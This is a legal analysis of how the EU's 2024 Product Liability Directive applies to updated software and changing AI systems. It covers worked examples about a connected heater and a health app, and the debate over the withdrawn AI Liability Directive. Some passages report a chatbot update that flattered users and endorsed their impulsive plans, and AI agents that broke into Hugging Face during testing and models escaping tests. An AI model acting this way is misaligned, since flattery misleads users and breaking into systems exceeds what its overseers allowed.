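The support period offers the most certainty, because buyers know the end date when they pay and manufacturers can budget for it. It would also be odd to hold a company liable for not supplying an update that the law on updates no longer requires. But the Directive does not mention the support period, and the manufacturer sets it. If liability ended automatically on that date, a manufacturer could limit its liability by choosing an earlier one, which would be hard to reconcile with the ban on excluding liability in Article 15.

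The product's expected life fits the definition of a defect better, because people are entitled to expect a product to stay safe for as long as they can reasonably be expected to use it. It also has some support in recital 51, which refers to manufacturers' responsibilities for the safety of products "throughout their lifecycle". The drawback is uncertainty, because a court may have to decide years later how long people could expect a heater to last. The support period should match the expected life, since the Act requires it to reflect that life, but the two differ when a manufacturer chooses a five-year support period for a product that people keep for twelve years.

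The third candidate is the expiry period in Article 17. The right to compensation ends ten years after the product was placed on the market, unless the injured person has started proceedings by then. The period is 25 years if she could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear. This might help a patient who develops cancer fifteen years after a scanner with uncorrected software gave her too much radiation. The longer period does not apply to property damage.

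The expiry period is the only one of the three that the Directive sets, but it limits claims and does not require every product to stay safe for ten years. Recital 57 justifies it because products age and safety standards rise, which is a reason to expect less of an old product. The best reading is probably that liability can last for the product's expected life, with the expiry period as the outer limit. The published end of support is then evidence of what people could expect, but it isn't decisive. On this view, how long liability lasts depends mainly on the definition of a defect in Article 7, and a court may reasonably expect longer protection against a house fire than against a lost game score.

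Within the expiry period, a claimant must also sue within three years of the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company (Article 16).

According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance on the Act treats stand-alone software as placed on the market when the manufacturer first supplies it, so later downloads of the same version do not count as new placements. If courts apply that approach to Article 17, someone who downloads a nine-year-old version will have only one year of protection left. A substantial modification restarts the expiry period.

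Manufacturers can reduce the risk through design. For example, remote attackers cannot reach a heater that disconnects from the internet when support ends and then works from a dial. A message announcing the end of support is less effective because it leaves the heater connected.

### A worked example: the connected heater

Suppose Elena buys a connected heater directly from its manufacturer on 1 February 2028, the day it is placed on the market. The manufacturer ends support on 1 February 2033. In August 2034 researchers discover a flaw that lets a stranger override the thermostat. The manufacturer could write a patch within weeks but does nothing. In October a hacker turns the heater to full power while Elena is away, starting a fire that causes 40,000 euros of damage to her flat and furniture.

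The 2024 Directive and the Act both apply. The hacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the manufacturer could have supplied an update. Assume first that the defect arose only in 2034, when the method of attack became known. The result then depends on how long people were entitled to expect updates:

| Reading | Protection ends | Elena receives |
|---|---|---|
| Support period | 1 February 2033 | Nothing |
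| Expected life of six years | 1 February 2034 | Nothing |
| Expected life of twelve years | 1 February 2040, but she must sue by 1 February 2038 | 40,000 euros |
| Ten-year expiry period | 1 February 2038 | 40,000 euros |

If expected life is the right test, Elena needs evidence of how long such heaters last. The Act requires the manufacturer to record the information it used to set the support period and to keep that file for at least ten years after placing the heater on the market (Article 13(8) and (13)). She can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose it under Article 9 of the Directive. If the file shows that the manufacturer expected twelve years of use, its five-year support period was too short. Elena can then argue that the Act required a patch in 2034 and that the court should presume a defect.

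She could also argue that the heater was defective from the start, because the flaw was already in its code in 2028. If the court agrees, the later-defect defence fails. She can then recover 40,000 euros under either reading, unless the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the flaw.

Now suppose the manufacturer did supply a free patch on 1 September 2034, and Elena dismissed three notifications in the heater's app that the patch fixed a fire risk. If the defect arose in 2034, the manufacturer can use the later-defect defence and she receives nothing under any of the readings. If the heater was defective from the start, the manufacturer is liable, but the court may reduce the award because of her fault. Halving the award would leave her with 20,000 euros, and the court could also refuse compensation entirely.

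If the fire spread to a neighbour's flat, Elena's carelessness would not reduce the neighbour's compensation, because she is a third party to his claim. But if the later-defect defence succeeds, his claim against the manufacturer also fails, and he would have to sue Elena or the hacker under national law.

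## AI systems that keep changing after sale

An AI system can change after sale in three ways. Its provider may replace or retrain the model, the trained program that produces the system's answers. The system may learn from its users as it runs. Another company may fine-tune it by training it further for its own purposes. The 2024 Directive has no special regime for AI, so the same tests for defect and control apply to all three kinds of change, but the defendant may differ.

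### Who is liable for each kind of change

A provider that replaces or retrains its model has made a software update, so it can't use the defence that the defect arose after sale (Article 11(2)(b)). A model built into another company's product is a component, so its developer can be liable too. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone because of its AI model.

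A product that learns in use can change without an update. Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's habits to carry things faster, and one day it knocks her over. The court must consider the robot's ability to keep learning when it assesses whether the robot was defective (Article 7(2)(c)). According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. The European Law Institute reads this to mean that the hazardous ability to learn can itself be the defect. The later-defect defence then fails because the robot had that ability when it was sold. The owner can also argue that the defect arose later from software within the manufacturer's control, since recital 50 expressly mentions machine-learning algorithms. If the robot learns offline and can't receive updates, it is safer to argue that the ability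 to learn was the defect, because the manufacturer may have lost control of the robot after sale.

Under Recital 32, unexpected behaviour is not always a defect. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, asked Bertuzzi what safety people are entitled to expect from a program that teaches itself. A court could answer by looking at the limits on what a robot can learn. People may not know how fast the robot should learn to move, but they can expect its design to stop it from learning to move dangerously fast.

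Fine-tuning can make another party liable. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer (Article 8(2)). A firm that fine-tunes a general model to recommend medicine doses and sells the result is therefore liable if the doses are dangerous. The firm has a defence if the defect lies in a part that its modification did not affect (Article 11(1)(g)), but this will be hard to prove because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the intended task.

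The original developer may also be liable. If it offers fine-tuning on its own servers, it performs or authorises the modification and will find it hard to deny control. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this idea of control does not fit the nature of software, whose features depend on how customers use it. Article 11(1)(f) partly addresses this objection by giving component makers a defence when their customer's design caused the defect.

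### Openly released models

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity (Article 2(2)). If a company builds a model exempt under this rule into a commercial product, the company, not the developer, is liable for the model's defects (recital 15).

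It is less clear whether the exemption for free and open-source software applies when a large company gives away its model weights to attract customers to its paid services. Recital 14 treats software as commercial if the supplier charges for it or collects personal data for purposes beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The company might do neither. But recital 26 treats free products in a sponsoring campaign as commercial, and giving away weights to attract customers is comparable. The licence also matters, because software whose licence forbids certain uses may not count as "free and open-source".

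A developer that releases model weights commercially is liable for defects in the weights as it published them. It can't change copies on other people's computers, so it has a good argument that those copies are outside its control and that the later-defect defence applies when someone else's fine-tuning makes them dangerous. A claimant could reply that publishing a corrected version counts as supplying an update, but that reply is weak if the user never installs the new version.

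### When a modification creates a new product

Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. If safety law sets no threshold, Article 4(18) sets two conditions. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Recital 39 describes a looser test in which any one of several effects is enough, but the article should prevail.

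The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on the safety of AI systems, has its own definition of a substantial modification. It is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in that assessment. A provider could therefore plan at launch to retrain its scan-reading system every month within stated limits, without creating a new product each time.

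A provider can still be liable for a change it planned. If the March retraining makes the system miss tumours, the retraining is still a software update within the provider's control. Planning the change affects only whether the law treats the system as new, and so whether the expiry period restarts (Article 17(1)(b)).

Under Recital 40, continuous learning can also amount to a substantial modification, and the modified product counts as made available when the modification is "actually made". A system that changes slightly every day has no single date of modification, so the parties would probably have to reconstruct one from test results.

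### A worked example: the health app

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company launches an AI health app that suggests bedtimes and exercise. On 1 June 2030 the company replaces the model, and the app starts recommending painkiller doses, which the original risk assessment did not cover. The new purpose creates a new hazard, so the update is a substantial modification.

The expiry period for the original app ends on 1 March 2037, and the period for the modified app ends on 1 June 2040. In September 2038 Pavel follows the app's advice, takes too much of a painkiller and damages his liver. He sues in 2039, and his claim is in time only because the period restarted. The restart does not help someone who was injured by the old version in May 2030.

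Suppose instead that the exercise planner, which the company has not touched since 2027, injures Pavel in 2038. The company can argue that a new painkiller feature should not extend its liability for old code. But Pavel has the better argument on the wording, because Article 17(1)(b) refers to the modified product as a whole, and the defence for unaffected parts is open only to someone who modifies another manufacturer's product.

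### Apps launched before December 2026

Suppose the company launched the app in October 2026 and replaced its model in 2028. A user injured in 2029 would much prefer to claim under the 2024 Directive, because the old law would let the company use the later-defect defence.

She argues that a substantially modified product is a new one (recital 39), made available when the modification takes place (recital 40). The ten-year expiry period restarts for the same reason, so it would be odd to treat the app as new for that period but as old when deciding which law applies. If it were treated as old, a company could keep an app from 2026 under the old rules for decades, even after replacing all of its code.

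The company can reply that placing on the market means the *first* supply (Article 4(8)), which for this app was in October 2026. Recital 40 describes the modified product as "made available", a term that also covers later supplies. The Directive also has no express rule for older products that are later modified, although legislators included one in the Cyber Resilience Act, which they signed on the same day.

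The user's argument is probably stronger if the modification is substantial, because supplying a new product for the first time counts as placing it on the market. If the update is routine, the company should win. If a different company developed the 2028 model and first marketed it that year, the user can also avoid this dispute by suing that developer and arguing that the model is itself a product under the new law.

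### What the development-risk defence leaves

Legislators kept the development-risk defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, against the Expert Group's advice. However, the defence no longer depends only on knowledge at the time of launch. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge at launch "or" during the period of the manufacturer's control. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which weighs against reading the "or" as letting the manufacturer choose the earlier date. The better reading is that a company that keeps updating its system must also keep up with research on it.

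Suppose researchers discover in 2029 how to detect that a chatbot makes eating disorders worse. The defence then fails against a user harmed in 2030. On a literal reading, it also fails against a user harmed in 2028, because the company still controlled the chatbot when researchers made the discovery. A court may well think it fairer to ignore discoveries made after the injury.

The defence is harder to apply to a system known to be unpredictable. The manufacturer will say that nobody could have discovered this particular behaviour, while the claimant will say that the defect was the system's capacity to behave in unexpected and harmful ways, which was common knowledge. She can cite recital 32 and a 1995 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about an exploding mineral-water bottle. The court refused the defence because the danger was known, even if no one could have found the flaw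 in that bottle.

If that argument always succeeded, AI companies would never have the defence, even though legislators chose to keep it. A sensible test would be whether the *kind* of harm was discoverable. A company that knows its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice can't rely on the defence just because it didn't foresee a particular piece of advice. It might still have the defence if conversations with chatbots turned out to cause an illness that no research had linked to them.

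The answer may also differ between countries. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must cover specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. An exclusion for AI medical devices might be easier to justify than one for all software.

### Proving what a retired version did

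Suppose a user receives harmful advice in April, the provider replaces the model in May, and she sues in November. She can no longer test the version that harmed her.

Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal (Article 9(1)). This could include the old weights, the instructions the provider gave the model, safety test results and records of which version answered her. The provider may also have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds (recital 42). The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. The provider can in turn ask for the user's records (Article 9(2)), which may include very private conversations.

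The presumption of defect for withheld evidence (Article 10(2)(a)) may not apply if the provider deleted the old model before anyone complained, because the model is no longer at its disposal. National rules on destroying evidence would then matter. Under Recital 46, a product without legally required logging functions is presumed defective, which closes part of this gap.

Under Article 10(4), the court must presume defect, causation or both if a claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving them after disclosure but shows that they are likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of such difficulties, and under it the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. Christiane Wendehorst, a former member of the Expert Group, told Bertuzzi that the provision was a "loose cannon" because nobody can predict how national courts will use it.

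A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective (recital 30). If the court treats a model version as a series, one user's successful claim could help everyone who used that version. The provider would reply that answers vary with each user's prompts and stored history, but it can make that case properly only if it has kept the version and can rerun the conversation.

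### GPT-4o and the meaning of "information"

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The 2024 Directive does not cover those events, but suppose a similar update made a chatbot launched in 2027 encourage a user's delusions, and the user then developed a psychiatric illness.

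Because OpenAI would control the update, it could not use the later-defect defence. It might argue instead that a chatbot's words are information, which is not a product (recital 13), and cite the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). In that case, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it meant minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium.

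The European Law Institute would limit KRONE to information that software merely displays. If a platform shows a user's mistaken horseradish recipe unchanged, it is in the same position as the newspaper in KRONE. If the platform's AI system writes the recipe, or selects the dangerous one because of faulty training, the harm comes from how the software works. This view is more convincing because the court in KRONE asked whether the advice was one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics, and a chatbot's tendency to produce certain answers is a characteristic of the chatbot. A claim over flattery is stronger still, since it concerns the model's behaviour towards the user rather than one incorrect fact. But the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generated text, and a case about a chatbot that accurately quotes a mistaken website would be harder to decide.

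The user would then have to prove a defect. The model's withdrawal would help her, but disclosure of evidence might help more. OpenAI has said that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it released the model anyway because other results were good. The development-risk defence would probably fail, because researchers had described such flattery in language models years earlier.

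Her illness must be medically recognised and certified (recital 21), so distress alone is not enough. Causation is the weakest part of her claim. The update was live for only a few days, and OpenAI would point to her earlier health and other events in her life as possible causes. The court could presume causation if similar cases showed that such illness is typical of the defect (Article 10(3)), but there may be few such cases. Her chat history, with dates and model versions, would be her best evidence.

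### Harm that the Directive does not reach

Large-scale harm from AI may fall mostly on businesses, which can't claim under the Directive. Individuals can claim, but not for every kind of harm. If an AI agent steals someone's private files without deleting or corrupting them, the theft alone doesn't give that person a claim.

The Directive also leaves a gap for harm caused during internal testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Hugging Face has no claim under the Directive because it is a company. Even an injured individual might face the defence that the developer never placed the model on the market or put it into service (Article 11(1)(a)).

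She could answer that a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use (Article 4(10)(c)). In *Veedfald* (2001), the Court of Justice allowed a claim over a fluid that a hospital had made for use within its own health service. But a product is put into service only when it is first used in the Union in the course of a commercial activity (Article 4(9)). A test on American servers may not qualify, even if the damage occurs in Europe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported similar doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

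### The dispute over the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Euronews (2025) reported that April that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen wanted to implement the AI Act fully before proposing new rules, and preferred regulations to directives because member states implement directives differently. In December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

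The testing incidents revived the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026) in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of Parliament saw gaps in the protection of people and businesses when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the law back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI to shape global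 rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the proposal but that national governments had been reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had told Tech Policy Press that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims.

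Benifei is right about compensation, and Kokalari's reply does not address that point. But reviving the 2022 proposal would achieve less than some of its supporters want. It would have helped claimants, including companies with a claim under national law, to obtain evidence and prove fault. It would not have made developers strictly liable for accidents during testing, so van Sparrentak's plan needs a new law. That law would also need the support of national governments, whose reluctance helped to defeat the more modest 2022 proposal.
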